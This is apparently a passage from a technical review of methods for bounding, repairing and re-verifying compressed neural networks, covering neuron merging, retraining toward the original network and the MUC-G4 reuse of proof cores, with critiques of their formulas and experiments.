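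Prabhakar's algorithm finds the smallest network that this kind of merging can produce. It groups the neurons in each layer that have the same bias and activation function, then splits groups whose members receive different total weights. Exact matches are rare, so an approximate version lets biases and total weights differ by up to δ, but then there is no single best grouping. For example, with δ = 0.2 and incoming weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the neuron with weight 1.0 can merge with either of the others, but the three can't all merge.

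The approximate version comes with a proven bound on the output difference:

ε = b · ((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1)

Here k is the number of layers and, for ReLU networks, a is the size of the widest layer times the largest absolute weight. The factor b is proportional to δ and grows with the size of the inputs. The paper mistakenly prints (2/a)ᵏ, but its proof gives (2a)ᵏ.

For example, merging the two neurons in f(x) = max(0, 0.8x) + max(0, x) on [0, 1] gives 1.6x or 2x, depending on which weight the engineer keeps, and D is 0.2 either way. With a = 2, k = 2 and b = 0.56, the formula gives ε = 2.8, which is 14 times D, while the misprinted version would give zero. If the layers have 50 neurons and weights of up to 1, each additional layer multiplies the bound by about 100, so the bound is of little use for deep networks. Prabhakar reports no experiments. An engineer could still use the merging rule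 to create g and then compute a tighter ε with one of the tools for comparing two networks.

### Retraining toward the original

Mo and colleagues repair a compressed network by alternating between verification and retraining. They first compute the largest difference for each output over a set of inputs, using a joined network. They then retrain g on samples with new target outputs:

target = g(x) + δ/α

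where δ lists the largest differences f − g, one for each output, and α sets the size of the step. With α = 10, each target moves by a tenth of the largest difference. Using f's outputs as targets would be simpler, but they argue that this tends to cause overfitting. After three rounds of training on these samples, they compute the differences again. The process stops when the differences have fallen to two thirds of their original size, or after ten repetitions.

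In one experiment, quantization shrank an MNIST network from 855 to 226 KB and lowered its accuracy from 98 to 91 percent. The repair brought accuracy back to 98 percent. The experiment didn't include a comparison with ordinary additional training, which might also have recovered much of the accuracy.

In *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, Chen, Mo and colleagues focus on inputs where f and g differ most, for example by more than half of D. They add these inputs, with corrected outputs for g, to the training data and distill again. Their f is a random network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and g has two hidden layers of 5. They measure success by the approximate bisimulation error, which is the same as D.

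| Repair | What the figure measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Largest difference for each digit's score, averaged over the ten scores and ten images | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Chen and colleagues | Worst-case difference in L2 over the inputs [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] | 0.107 | 0.069 |

Mo and colleagues therefore show only that a mean improved. The mean difference over ten scores can be 0.10 even if one score differs by 1.0 and the others don't differ at all. Their plot for one image of a 9 does show g's guaranteed range moving closer to f's output on every score. They also appear to have used the ten measured images for retraining, so the improvement may be smaller on other images.

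Chen and colleagues show a fall of 36 percent in the worst case, but only for one small network with two inputs, and they report no mean.

Both correction formulas have a flaw as printed. They shift the target at each sample by a fraction of the largest difference in the set, regardless of the difference at that sample. If f exceeds g by 0.6 at the worst input, but g is 0.2 above f at some other sample, Mo and colleagues' formula with α = 10 raises the target at that sample by 0.06, which is the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues' formula always raises the target, because it adds a fraction of a norm, which is never negative.

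Chen and colleagues argue that distillation should reduce D because, at a high temperature (a setting that evens out the teacher's probabilities), it approximately minimizes the squared differences between f and g. But minimizing the sum of squares doesn't always minimize the largest difference. In the earlier distillation example, the teacher's outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 were 1 and 3, and the least-squares student used w = 1.4, which gives errors of 0.4 and 0.2. With w = 4/3, both errors are about 0.33. This raises the sum of squares from 0.20 to 0.22 but lowers D over [0, 2] from 0.4 to 0.33. A developer who needs a worst-case guarantee therefore has to compute ε again after retraining.

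### Reusing parts of the original's proof

An engineer who has proved a safety property for f will want to know whether it still holds for g. Enlarging the unsafe region, as in the ACAS Xu tests, lets a proof for one network apply to the other, but it requires a value for ε. *MUC-G4* doesn't need ε because it verifies g directly, using the proof for f to speed up the verification.

*MUC-G4* reuses the unsatisfiable cores mentioned earlier. Suppose one neuron is on only when x > 0.4 and another only when x < 0.3. They can't both be on, so this pair of conditions is a core. In a network with 12 neurons, this core rules out 1,024 of the 4,096 combinations of on and off. *MUC-G4* reduces each core until every remaining condition is necessary, since a shorter core rules out more combinations.

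After the engineer compresses f to g, the tool first checks whether each old core is still a contradiction in g. If it is, the tool can skip every combination that contains it; if not, the tool searches those combinations again. If f violated the property, the tool starts looking for a violation in g from the combination where it found f's.

Quantization usually moves the points at which neurons switch on by a small amount. If the conditions x > 0.4 and x < 0.3 become x > 0.41 and x < 0.29, they still contradict each other. Pruning can make a much larger change. If the second neuron is max(0, 0.3 − x) and pruning removes its connection to x, its output is always 0.3. Both neurons are then on whenever x > 0.4, and the core no longer holds. Removing a connection with a tiny weight does less harm because, like mild rounding, it moves the switching point only slightly.

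The experiments fit this explanation:

| | Quantized ACAS Xu networks | MNIST networks with 20% of connections pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Cores that survived | At least 90% in every case, and all of them in 17.4% of cases | At least 80% in 47.2% of cases, but under 20% in 16.7% |
| Average speedup | 14.1 times | 9.2 times |
| Previously unsettled cases now settled | 34.2% | 19.0% |

In three of the pruned cases, reusing the cores made verification much slower. The comparison between quantization and pruning is also indirect, because the two groups contain different networks and properties. A cleaner test would quantize and prune the same networks.

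The team measured the speedups against a basic solver that they built to isolate the effect of the cores, and they acknowledge that its overall performance may not be satisfactory. A strong verifier such as α,β-CROWN might check g from scratch faster than this solver does with the old proof. The pruning tests also left the remaining weights unchanged. If the network were repaired by retraining, the tool could still check the old cores safely, but fewer of them might hold.
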